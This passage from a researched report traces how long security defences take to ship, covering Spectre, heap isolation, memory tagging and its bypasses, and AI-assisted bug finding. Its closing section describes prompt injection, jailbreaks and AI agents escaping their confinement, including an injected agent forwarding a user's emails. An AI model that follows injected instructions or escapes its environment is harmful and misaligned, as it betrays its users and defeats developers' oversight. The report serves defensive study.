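| Kernel page-table isolation in major operating systems | Around January 2018 | About the same time |
| Site isolation in Chrome on desktops | July 2018 | 6 months after |
| Partial site isolation in Chrome on Android | 2019 | Under 2 years after |
| Site isolation in Firefox on desktops | From November 2021 | 3 years 10 months after |
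| General defence against Spectre variant 1 | None by September 2025 | At least 7 years 8 months, still running |

The private notice was long enough to turn KAISER into a product, but nobody could have built site isolation in six months. Firefox's date is probably a better guide than Chrome's to how long a browser maker needs when it starts work after the attack. The lack of separation between websites was already known when Chrome launched in September 2008, and counted from then, its users waited almost ten years rather than six months.

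### What stayed open

Spectre is a family of attacks, which researchers group by the kind of prediction each exploits. Variant 1 uses predictions about which of two paths a program will take, and variant 2 uses predictions about where in memory it will jump.

In September 2025 Apple wrote that there had been "no solution" to variant 1 in consumer operating systems, because general defences slowed the processor too much. The iPhone 17 has what Apple presents as a partial defence, which was added to protect its memory tagging and limits the kinds of data a leak can reach. By Apple's own estimate, an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code for an attack to work more than 95% of the time.

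Disabling speculation is the only robust protection, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Speed or security?* (2025), but that would sacrifice much of the speed of modern chips. *dfence* (2026) proposes a compromise in which software marks the points where the processor must not speculate. This would require changes to both processors and programs, so even if it works well, people would need new hardware to benefit.

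Processor makers built defences against variant 2, but researchers have repeatedly found ways round them. In August 2025, Semiconductor Engineering (2025) described work at ETH Zurich that defeated Intel's hardware protection on six generations of processors. *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (Gordon, 2026) reports that a year later two MIT researchers, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan, exploited a split-second gap in the defences of Intel and AMD chips. The gap fell between when the processor cleared its old predictions and when it next used them. The researchers read a Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel paid them a bounty instead, according to *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026).

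VUSec's attack of September 2026 is another form of variant 2. It affects software that generates code while running, including parts of browsers and the Linux kernel, on chips from several makers. The chip makers replied that their processors already had the necessary controls and that software should use them. Linux and Oracle had deployed mitigations by the time VUSec published.

These newer attacks are generally much slower than Meltdown. VUSec's exploit read 8 bytes per second from the Linux kernel. At that rate, copying 16 gigabytes of memory would take more than sixty years, compared with about nine hours at Meltdown's top speed. The comparison is rough, because the attacks and machines differ, but it suggests that copying large amounts of memory has become much harder. But an attacker who knows what to look for needs far less data, and VUSec's exploit still found the administrator's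 password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

Some newer platforms have also repeated the original mistakes. To save resources, Cloudflare runs small programs from different customers in the same process, much as browsers once did with websites. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* reported that researchers had used Spectre to steal a login token from a neighbouring program. At 12 bits per second, stealing a 300-character token would take a little over three minutes. Cloudflare says it has mitigated the attack.

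The same month, researchers showed that some commercial processors based on RISC-V, a newer and openly published design, were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that software defences written for other processors do not transfer directly to RISC-V, so developers will have to build new ones more than eight years after Spectre became public.

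## Use-after-free bugs: heap isolation and memory tagging

Site isolation keeps one website's data out of another's process, but an attacker can still take over the process itself. In browsers, use-after-free bugs became one of the main ways to do this. A use-after-free is a temporal memory error in which a program keeps using a heap block after freeing it. Google reported in 2020 that these bugs made up about half of Chrome's serious memory-safety bugs.

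Suppose a script on a web page deletes a button. The browser frees the button's block of memory, but the code that handles clicks still has a pointer to it. The browser then happens to store some text from the page in the same block. At the next click, it reads the text as if it were a button. A button's block normally records which code to run, so whoever wrote the page may be able to take over the process by choosing the text.

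A use-after-free bug rests on the false assumption that a pointer still leads to whatever it led to when the program stored it. Stack canaries do not catch the error because nothing overruns the stack. Non-executable memory, address randomization and pointer authentication take effect only later, when an attacker tries to use the bug to take control of the program.

### From heap overflows to Aurora

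The first public work on attacking the heap dealt with overflows. The Internet Explorer advisory of January 1998 concerned one, and Matt Conover and the group w00w00 published a tutorial in January 1999. Conover complained that some people recommended moving a vulnerable buffer off the stack as a fix. Meer quotes this complaint to show how poorly programmers understood heap attacks at the time.

In July 2000 Solar Designer described a general method of attack that corrupted the records of the allocator, the code that hands out heap blocks and takes them back. Windows XP Service Pack 2 began checking those records in August 2004, about four years later. That December, Conover and Oded Horovitz demonstrated a way around the checks, and Windows Vista later removed the structures their attack had used. By July 2007 Nicolas Waisman was calling the general method dead and expected attacks tailored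 to each application. Use-after-free exploits fit that description because they misuse the program's own objects and can work without corrupting the allocator's records.

Two other techniques made browser heaps easier to attack. In heap spraying, the attacker fills much of the heap with copies of the same data, so that even a badly aimed pointer will probably reach one of them. Barend-Jan Wever's Internet Explorer exploit made the technique well known in November 2004, although an exploit for Microsoft's web server had used it in June 2001. In March 2007 Alex Sotirov showed that a script on a web page could precisely control the layout of the browser's heap. Microsoft researchers presented Nozzle, a system for detecting heap spraying, in August 2009, nearly five years after Wever's exploit.

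On 12 January 2010, Google disclosed that attackers had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, later known as Operation Aurora, had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The attackers had exploited an unpatched use-after-free bug in Internet Explorer. Microsoft patched the bug nine days after Google's announcement, but took almost four and a half years to release a mitigation for use-after-free bugs as a class.

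The starting date is harder to choose here than for stack overflows. Meer's timeline runs to April 2010 but has no entry for Aurora, or for use-after-free under that name. Its closest entry is a January 2007 article on double frees, in which a program frees the same block of memory twice. Sotirov's March 2007 talk is a reasonable date for when the industry could have seen how exploitable these bugs would be in browsers, and by January 2010 Aurora had shown that the danger was real.

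### Isolating the heap in browsers

Heap isolation doesn't prevent a program from using a stale pointer. It tries to ensure that the pointer leads to nothing an attacker can use. A full version would intervene at three moments in the life of a block:

1. When the program requests the block, the allocator picks a region of memory according to what the block will hold. Buttons and other page elements go in one region, while text and other data from websites go in another. A stale pointer to a button can then lead only to another page element.
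2. When the program gives the block back, the allocator delays reusing it. It may wait until it finds no remaining pointers to the block, and it may overwrite the old contents in the meantime.
3. When the program touches the block again, or tries to give it back a second time, a check can test whether the block is still in use and of the expected type. If it isn't, the program stops.

Microsoft added versions of the first two measures to Internet Explorer in June and July 2014. The June update moved many of the objects that make up a web page into an isolated heap. The July update added delayed freeing, which kept released blocks for a while and checked the stack for leftover pointers to them before reusing them. Because both came with ordinary security updates, they reached existing users much faster than defences that needed a new processor. In February 2015, Microsoft paid $125,000 to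 researchers at HP who had found ways around the two measures. The researchers published their work that June, so the isolated heap was in use for at most a year before someone found a way around it.

Chrome already had an isolating allocator, PartitionAlloc, which Google introduced in its rendering engine in 2013. Apple's *Towards the next generation of XNU memory safety*, an article about the kernel of iPhones and Macs, compares it with two of Apple's own allocators. PartitionAlloc divides the heap into a few partitions, groups the blocks in each by size, and never reuses an address for a different partition or size. But the rendering engine had only four partitions, so a freed object's address could still go to any object of similar size in the same partition. Safari's IsoHeap is stricter, since an address that has held one type of object can never hold another. However, programmers have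 to opt in for each type, and it works only with C++.

Google's MiraclePtr, an addition to PartitionAlloc, deals with the stale pointers themselves. It replaces ordinary pointers in Chrome's source code with ones that count the pointers to each block of memory. If the browser frees a block while the count is above zero, the allocator overwrites the contents with filler and doesn't reuse the block until the count reaches zero. The bug remains in the program, but following the stale pointer leads only to the filler.

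Google rewrote more than 15,000 pointers in this way. It turned MiraclePtr on for Chrome's browser process on Windows and Android in May 2022, and extended it to other systems in 2023. The browser process was a sensible place to start because it is the sandbox's broker. Google had estimated that MiraclePtr would protect against about half of the use-after-free bugs there. In early 2024 it reported that MiraclePtr protected against 57% of the reported use-after-free bugs in Chrome's privileged processes. That is a share of bugs, not of attacks, and the other 43% remained potentially exploitable.

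### Apple's kernel

Apple believes no mainstream kernel used type isolation when Apple began working on it, although something similar was developed around the same time for grsecurity, a set of hardening patches for Linux.

According to its article, Apple wanted to intervene early in an attack because the attacker has few tools at that point and must work around both the defence and the peculiarities of one bug. Most kernel exploits build up in stages, from a bug that corrupts a little memory to the ability to read and write anywhere in kernel memory. An attacker who has reached that later stage can often use the same bypass with any bug. Azad's 2019 bypass of pointer authentication started from there.

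In September 2020, iOS 14 stopped the kernel from reusing most addresses for objects of a different size, and moved blocks of pure data into a separate area. In September 2021, iOS 15 added kalloc_type, which separates objects of the same size by type. The compiler gives each type a signature, a string with one digit for every eight bytes. A 1 stands for a pointer and a 2 for other data, so "12" describes an object with a pointer followed by a number. The signatures record where the pointers are in each type, which matters because attackers particularly want the kernel to treat data they supplied as a pointer.

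Ideally every type would have its own region, but that would have wasted too much memory. An early iOS 16 kernel had 3,574 such types, and Apple's memory budget allowed 200 regions. Merging types with the same or very similar signatures left 1,482 groups, which the kernel randomly assigns to regions each time the device starts. An exploit that relies on two types sharing a region may therefore stop working after a restart.

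Apple argues that leaks weaken this kind of randomness less than they weaken address randomization. An attacker who learned the whole arrangement of regions would know which types could replace each other on that device until its next restart, but could not change the arrangement. This seems right, though Apple admits that an attacker with several exploits prepared could choose whichever suited the arrangement.

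The article also describes other weaknesses. Types in the same group always share a region, regardless of the randomization. Only 29.6% of types had a group to themselves, half shared a group with at least three others, and the largest group contained 228 types. Programmers also sometimes store pointers in fields meant for numbers, which makes the object's signature inaccurate. Type isolation does little against overflows from one block into the next.

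Adoption took a lot of work because programmers had to state the type at every place where the kernel requested memory. Leaving some code out could have made matters worse, since the unconverted objects would share their regions with fewer others and so become more predictable. Apple's kernel also includes nearly 300 extensions, such as drivers, written in many styles. Apple changed its compiler to report mistakes, and by iOS 16, a year after the first release, it had converted about 95% of the kernel code for its mobile devices. It added an equivalent allocator for ordinary programs, xzone malloc, with iOS 17 in September 2023.

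### How memory tagging works

Software allocators protect memory in whole pages, which are 16 kilobytes each on an iPhone. One page can hold hundreds of small objects. Memory tagging uses processor support to protect these objects from one another, which isolation by region does not do.

The allocator gives each block of memory a tag, a small number that the processor stores separately from the block's contents. The allocator also puts this tag in the unused top bits of the pointer it returns. On every access, the processor compares the two tags and prevents the access if they differ. The operating system can then stop the program.

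Suppose three neighbouring blocks of memory, A, B and C, have the tags 3, 9 and 14. The program has a pointer to B that also carries the tag 9. Later the program frees B, and the allocator reissues the block with the tag 5.

| Access | Tag in the pointer | Tag on the memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program writes inside B | 9 | 9 | Allowed |
| The program writes past the end of B into C | 9 | 14 | Blocked |
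| The program uses its old pointer after the allocator has reissued B | 9 | 5 | Blocked |

Tagging therefore covers both spatial and temporal errors, and it catches them at the first wrong access, before the attacker has gained anything.

Tags in Arm's design have four bits, which allows 16 values, so a pointer with a random tag has a one in 16 chance of matching. If a program restarts with fresh tags after every crash, an attacker has slightly better than even odds of a match within 11 attempts. An attacker who needs two independent matches succeeds about once in 256 attempts. A failed guess stops the program and leaves a record, and a failed guess against the kernel normally restarts the whole device, so a targeted person might notice. Detecting overflows into the next block doesn't have to depend on chance, because the allocator can ensure that neighbouring blocks never have the same tag.

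Tagging's drawbacks explain why it took so long to reach consumers. Each tag covers 16 bytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple M5 architecture suffers first privilege escalation exploit*, so tagging all of a device's memory would use about 3% of it for tags. The processor also has to look up and compare tags constantly. And a block has only one tag, so an overflow between parts of the same object goes undetected.

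### From a debugging tool to a default

According to Apple, Arm published its first memory tagging specification, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), in 2019. Arm published it as a tool to help developers find bugs. Developers can accept a slightly late error report, so MTE has a faster mode that lets a program run briefly after a tag mismatch, which may give an attacker enough time to act. The processor also did not check access to untagged memory, which includes global variables. Apple judged these weaknesses unacceptable in a defence and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, released in 2022.

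Google sold the first phone with memory tagging, the Pixel 8, in October 2023, but left the feature off by default. Apple writes that Google offered it in 2024 to people who joined a programme for users at particular risk. As with OpenBSD and non-executable memory, a small project was bolder. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025) notes that GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system for Pixel phones, was using its own implementation before Apple released one.

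Apple calls Google's offer a "great first step" but says that Android did not integrate tagging deeply enough. Apple is Google's competitor, but independent researchers had shown in two attacks, StickyTags and TikTag, that speculative execution on Pixel phones could reveal the tags. These attacks defeated tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel before any large phone maker had turned it on for all users.

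Apple released Memory Integrity Enforcement, or MIE, in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It combines the isolating allocators with enhanced tagging, always in the mode that stops a program immediately, and covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. To limit the slowdown, Apple uses the allocators wherever they are enough and tags only the smaller blocks within a region. Its engineers knew in advance how often the operating system would check tags, so they could design the new A19 chips for that load.

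MIE also has to keep the tags secret. Apple designed the chips so that a tag's value cannot affect speculative execution, which the attacks on Pixel phones had exploited. The allocator frequently reseeds the random number generator that picks the tags.

### Apple's test

Apple's own attack team worked on Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. Microsoft had done much the same with Return Flow Guard, but Apple's team had time to remove the weaknesses it found, partly because it started before the hardware design was final.

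The team then tested the result against exploit chains, sequences of exploits that together take over a phone, that attackers had used against Apple's devices. Companies that sell spyware to governments had built most of them. In all six chains charted in Apple's article, the allocators, the tagging or both stopped the attack, usually at several steps. The team tried to repair the chains by substituting other bugs but could not get any chain to work.

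The attackers had written these chains for phones without MIE, so the chains' failure is weaker evidence than it appears. Apple recognised this and also examined newer vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive MIE. It found that a few kinds of memory corruption remained possible but judged them too unreliable to build an exploit on. Apple's assessment of its own product supports the claim that MIE would have forced spyware companies to start again with new bugs, but it is little guide to how long they would need.

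### The intervals

The table counts from Sotirov's talk and from Google's disclosure of Aurora.

| Defence | On by default | Since March 2007 | Since January 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartitionAlloc in Chrome's rendering engine | 2013 | About 6 years | About 3 years |
| Isolated heap in Internet Explorer | June 2014 | 7 years 3 months | 4 years 5 months |
| kalloc_type in iOS 15 | September 2021 | 14 years 6 months | 11 years 8 months |
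| MiraclePtr in Chrome on Windows and Android | May 2022 | 15 years 2 months | 12 years 4 months |
| xzone malloc in iOS 17 | September 2023 | 16 years 6 months | 13 years 8 months |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement in the iPhone 17 | September 2025 | 18 years 6 months | 15 years 8 months |

Both starting events concern browsers, so they fit the first two rows best. The iPhone did not go on sale until June 2007, and its kernel was never exposed to Aurora. But the general problem was the same, and the choice of starting date does not explain Apple's long delays, since the iPhone kernel got type isolation more than fourteen years after the first model.

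For tagging, the shipping lag is about six years if Arm's first specification counts as the working defence, or three years if the enhanced version does. Pointer authentication went from Arm's announcement to the iPhone in less than two years. Arm and Apple were involved in both, so poor coordination probably doesn't explain the difference. A processor has to check tags on ordinary reads and writes, which are far more frequent than the points in a program where it checks signed pointers. Apple also spent part of the time getting the tagging specification changed.

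Tagging coverage is still low. *Operating system integrity*, in Apple's security guide, says that MIE requires an A19 or M5 chip or later. *Update your iPhone, iPad, or Mac* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Apple was still issuing security updates for the iPhone 11 in September 2026. Six generations of supported phones therefore had the software allocators but no tagging. New phones were not fully covered either. Apple made tagging available to other developers from the start, but they have to enable it in their own apps, including the messaging and social media apps through which an attacker can reach a particular person.

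### The first bypasses

In May 2026 Calif, a small security firm, announced what it believed was the first public Mac kernel exploit that works with MIE turned on. On an M5 Mac running macOS 26.4.1, it gave full control to someone who could already run programs on the machine. The holding time was therefore about eight months, counted from the release of the iPhone 17.

Bruce Dang, one of the firm's researchers, found the bugs on 25 April, and the exploit was working by 1 May. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the bugs and develop the exploit. Calif wrote that the model found the bugs quickly because they were of known types, but that getting past MIE still took human expertise. The people were experienced; Dion Blazakis, who joined the firm that week, had presented a way round Windows Vista's non-executable memory and address randomization in February 2010.

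The six days Calif spent on the exploit are not comparable to the five years it took to build the defence, because they exclude Calif's earlier research into writing exploits that survive memory tagging. The exploit also assumed an attacker who was already running a program on the computer, whereas the spyware chains that Apple wants to make more expensive have to begin from outside. Nobody has published how long the same team would have needed on a Mac without MIE, which would show how much time the defence added.

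Apple has since fixed the bugs, and Calif withheld the technical details until it did. In July, Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* confirmed that the fixes were available in macOS 26.6. They patch only two vulnerabilities, so they do not rule out another exploit that gets past MIE with different bugs.

At the Hexacon conference in Paris in October 2026, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro, which removed Apple's restrictions on what the phone can run. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that the jailbreak got past the memory protection, which had therefore held on iPhones for about thirteen months. The jailbreak also survived a restart without help from a computer, and WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) notes that nobody had publicly shown this on current Apple hardware since iOS 9.

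This result is more worrying than the one on the Mac because the attacker needed nothing running on the phone beforehand. The victim only had to open a file that arrived in a message, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*. AI again helped find the flaws. Calif said it would not release the jailbreak publicly, that it had reported the flaws to Apple or soon would, and that iOS 27.2 closed most of them.

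On 3 November Calif demonstrated an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, which Apple offers to people at high risk. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* that the compromise persisted after the phone was updated to iOS 27.2. Installing a patch may therefore do little for someone whose phone is already compromised.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers who reported their findings to Apple. There seems to be no public evidence yet that spyware has defeated MIE on a victim's phone. Apple says MIE disrupts every known exploit chain against modern versions of iOS, including two recently leaked exploit kits, Coruna and Darksword. In September 2026 Apple patched a flaw that attackers may have used against selected people with versions older than iOS 27. But Arntz does not report which phone models the targets had, and most phones that could run those versions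 lacked memory tagging.

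## How AI changes the speed of exploitation and patching

Calif's researchers found their Mac kernel bugs quickly with an AI model's help, but getting past memory tagging still took human expertise. Similarly, for defenders in 2026, AI made finding bugs much faster and patching them somewhat faster, but there is little sign so far that new mitigations arrive sooner. Speeding up one of these doesn't automatically speed up the others, since a company can fix a thousand bugs without changing the assumption that made them exploitable.

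### Finding and fixing bugs

In 2025 Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Calif used, found 271 of them. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One of the bugs Mozilla described publicly was 15 years old, and another was 20.

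A few months earlier, most AI-written bug reports had been plausible but wrong, and had wasted developers' time. Mozilla attributes the improvement to better models and better "harnesses", the software that lets a model write and run a test for each suspected bug and discard any it cannot reproduce.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. One of the bugs had survived for more than 13 years and let a compromised rendering engine trick the browser process into reading the user's files. Chrome's designers had worried about this kind of broker bug in 2008.

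AI also drafts candidate fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities, and developers review the fixes. Mozilla describes a more laborious process, with over 100 people contributing code and "long days over the last few months".

These counts measure bugs removed, and attackers might never have found most of them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave a small group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, early access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. IBM joined in May and about 150 more organisations in June, but independent researchers got no access.

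Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the vulnerabilities published in the products of 13 Glasswing firms with those of 267 Chinese firms, from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using its models, so none of them could join Glasswing. The comparison assumes that without Glasswing, published vulnerabilities would have grown by the same proportion in both groups. Mosk also used a second comparison group of 26 large firms from outside China, but only until May, because some may have gained access in June.

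The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. High-impact disclosures rose more, to about two and a half times their previous number. Relative to the 26 other firms, the rise was only about 40%, with weaker statistical evidence. The shorter period probably explains part of the difference, since the largest increases came from June onwards.

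Mosk found no sign that fixing flaws had become a bottleneck. Vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by one large outside programme, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Mosk cites Anthropic's count of over 10,000 serious flaws that its partners had found in a month, most of them not yet disclosed, whereas Mosk's own estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. A large undisclosed backlog may therefore have built up.

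Publishing more flaws could also have helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but Mosk found no detectable change in the number of exploited vulnerabilities when comparing the Glasswing firms with the 26 others. Publishing more vulnerabilities lowers the share even if attackers exploit the same number as before.

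Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". Exploitation is rare, and in the main comparison attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities within three months. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing firms but not a moderate change in either direction. So the extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers in the first six months, but nobody has yet shown that attackers ran short of bugs. Most of the zero-days attackers used in that period were probably developed before the project began.

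### How quickly attackers exploit a bug

Mosk could not tell whether attackers had become faster, because only five Glasswing vulnerabilities from the months after the launch were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure.

Other statistics on time to exploit vary widely. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an average of five days for vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in 2023. In their own data, the median time from disclosure to the first evidence of exploitation is 298 days. Much of the difference arises because their data include old bugs that catalogues listed years later.

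They also checked how often exploitation came before the patch, which was possible only for the 590 vulnerabilities with a dated patch. They excluded 135 with unreliable exploitation dates and 89 whose patch and exploitation dates they could not put in order. Of the remaining 366, evidence of a patch came first for 307. Evidence of exploitation came first for the other 59, and the patch followed after a median of 7.6 days.

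The 7.6-day figure is unreliable. For 50 of the 59 vulnerabilities, the exploitation date came only from a catalogue listing. For 42, the patch date came from Red Hat, a Linux distributor whose packages can appear months after the original fix. An earlier run of the study counted the publication of exploit code as an attack, and correcting that error cut the median from 39.5 to 10.6 days. With dates this poor, it is very hard to check a claim that AI has shortened the time to exploit by a week or two.

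Tests of what the models can do are better evidence. Mosk cites an academic benchmark in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities. The human developers RAND studied needed a median of 22 days per exploit. Attackers with a comparable model would very likely work faster.

Attackers may not have to wait long for a comparable model. According to Mosk, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models perform about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download those Chinese models. If the gap holds, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders would last less than a year.

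### Releasing patches sooner

A published fix helps attackers as well as users, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the bug was. Security engineers call the resulting attacks "N-day" attacks. The "patch gap" is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users.

On 29 June 2026, Apple released a set of security fixes to everyone as version 26.5.2 instead of waiting for iOS 26.6 and macOS 26.6, whose test versions already contained them. Apple told Reuters that AI could speed up the development of hacking tools, so it needed to get fixes to customers sooner after making them public, according to MacRumors' *Apple Released iOS 26.5.2 Security Fixes Early to Thwart AI-Assisted Hacks* (2026). Apple knew of no attacks using the flaws. The first test version had come out in late May, so some fixes may have been visible for about five weeks by then.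 macOS 26.6 was available by the end of July, so Mac users got the fixes at most about a month sooner.

Zero Day Initiative's *The June 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026) counts 37 flaws fixed in that release, 31 of them in Apple's browser engine or its video-call code. SC Media's *Apple releases early security updates, citing AI-driven exploit acceleration* (2026) reports that AI tools found four of the browser engine flaws.

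In September 2026 Apple fixed 273 vulnerabilities at once. Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) attributes the number to the "new normal" of AI-assisted discovery. AI seems to explain part of it, but the fixes arrived with Apple's new operating systems, and such a release would probably be large in any year. Attackers were already exploiting one of the vulnerabilities, a flaw in the Mac's screen sharing that Apple had first patched on 6 August.

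Browser makers changed their regular schedules.

| Browser | Earlier schedule | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Major version every four weeks since 2021, weekly security updates since 2023 | Major version every two weeks from 8 September; trial of two security releases a week |
| Firefox | Major version every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller release in between | Weekly smaller releases planned from Firefox 151; major version every two weeks from 1 September |

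AI was only one motive for the faster release cycles. When Google announced Chrome's two-week cycle in March, Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, emphasised access to new features as well as fixes. By September, in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026), they also cited the number of patches that automated AI discovery generated. Mozilla's new schedule partly reflected how often it was already releasing updates. Firefox 152 alone had needed up to six smaller releases, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026).

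Microsoft announced a similar acceleration, according to it-daily, and Mason and Ravichandran list the company among those adopting the faster browser schedule. Microsoft still releases its main security updates once a month, on Patch Tuesday.

### Writing patches and installing them

Four years before these changes, Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled which kind of speed would matter most. For each day after a vulnerability becomes public, they multiply the share of systems that are still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists. The result is the share of systems an attacker could exploit. They took three delays from earlier studies:

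- **Writing the exploit.** The chance that one exists after t days is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t). That is about 13% after one day and 52% after 55.
- **Writing the patch.** For 78% of vulnerabilities a patch exists before disclosure. The model covers the other 22%, half of which have a patch within about ten days.
- **Installing the patch.** Once a patch is available, the share of systems that have installed it after t days is 1 − e^(−t/144). Half have it after 100 days.

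With these values, the exploitable share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. If developers wrote every patch instantly, the formulas give a peak of about 36%. If developers took as long as before but users installed patches five times faster, it would be about 28%. Faster installation lowers the peak more because installation is the longest delay.

If attackers could write an exploit for every bug on the day it became public, every unpatched system would be exposed at once. Even if a patch were ready that day, half the systems would still be exposed 100 days later. If installation were five times faster, it would take 20 days to reach that point.

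Events since then mostly support the model. Google says assessing, fixing, testing and releasing a Chrome patch takes one to two days, and the wait for users to restart the browser can add significantly to the risk. Chrome on the Mac now restarts itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace most of the running browser piece by piece without a restart. Patching is harder for many organisations because they cannot take some systems offline or want proof that an update will not disrupt their work.

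However, the model covers only the period after a vulnerability becomes public, so it leaves out the backlog of undisclosed bugs waiting to be fixed. An attacker with a good AI model could find one of these bugs before the vendor fixes it. With thousands of bugs in the backlog, the speed of writing and testing patches matters a great deal.

Lohn and Jackson also asked whether the supply of bugs would run out. They assume that the rate of discovery falls with time t as t^(−α). If α is above 1, as it was for simple automated testing, the supply eventually runs out, but if α is below 1, as it was for people in a bug bounty programme (about 0.4), both defenders and attackers can keep finding new bugs for years. Mozilla reports that it has not exhausted the supply of bugs in Firefox but is pleased with the trajectory. A few months of data are not enough to tell whether α is above or below 1 for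 AI.

### Proofs and safer languages

Preventing bugs would avoid the race between exploitation and patching. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) contrasts this with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. The comparison is loose, because the seL4 proof covered the behaviour of a whole kernel and many of the new properties are probably narrower, but the reduction in effort is still large.

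A proof of this kind derives a precise statement about a program from its code. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. One such proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, it rules out even bugs that nobody has found, which testing cannot do.

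That proof covers only single-threaded programs and does not extend to larger inputs. A program without memory errors can still show a document to the wrong person. A proof about a program's memory accesses would not have stopped Spectre, which exploited the processor. Someone also has to check that the proved statement is the one users need.

Memory-safe languages give a weaker guarantee but suit far more code. Most of Chromium is still in C++, but Google plans to use Rust, a memory-safe language, to write new components and replace old ones with many past bugs, such as the code that reads images and fonts. Google expects AI to speed up projects that would otherwise have taken years or never happened, but it doesn't give a figure for how much code AI has converted.

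### Why mitigations still take longer

AI can probably shorten the part of a mitigation's shipping lag spent rewriting code, since it is well suited to repetitive edits like those behind MiraclePtr and kalloc_type. Google is now extending MiraclePtr to more of Chrome's libraries and adding heap isolation that separates data containing pointers from data without them. Apple shipped a similar separation in its kernel in 2021, so Google is catching up on this. It is too early to say whether AI has shortened the delay.

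Mitigations are still worth having, even when they arrive late. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which a script's objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla stopped fixing these cases one by one and made prototypes unchangeable by default. When it later read the logs of its AI bug hunts, it found that the AI had tried many times to escape this way and that the change had blocked every attempt.

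Hardware and compatibility delay the other mitigations. An AI model can help design a chip or test a driver, but it cannot add memory tagging to existing devices whose hardware lacks it, such as the iPhone 11. A software maker may get its code ready for a shadow stack in days instead of months, but its customers will still need processors that support one.

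## AI failures so far: prompt injection, jailbreaks and agent containment

The intervals used for browsers and operating systems also apply to defences for AI systems, although the AI record is only about four years long. That record covers three kinds of failure. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in text that it was only meant to process. In a jailbreak, a user persuades a model to break its rules. In a containment failure, an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending emails) escapes the environment its developers confined it to. Calling a containment failure an exploit class stretches the term, because it needs no outside attacker, but it too rests on a false assumption, in this case that the agent will not look for a way out or will not find one.

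### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email it has to work on as one stream of text. Developers assumed that the model would follow their instructions and treat everything else as material to work on. On 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of this assumption failing, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat most other attacks on web software but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". The security company Preamble says it had privately told OpenAI about the flaw that May, which would mean the flaw was known a few months before it became public.

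The damage from a successful attack depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes text may produce something silly, while an agent with access to an inbox may forward the emails to a stranger.

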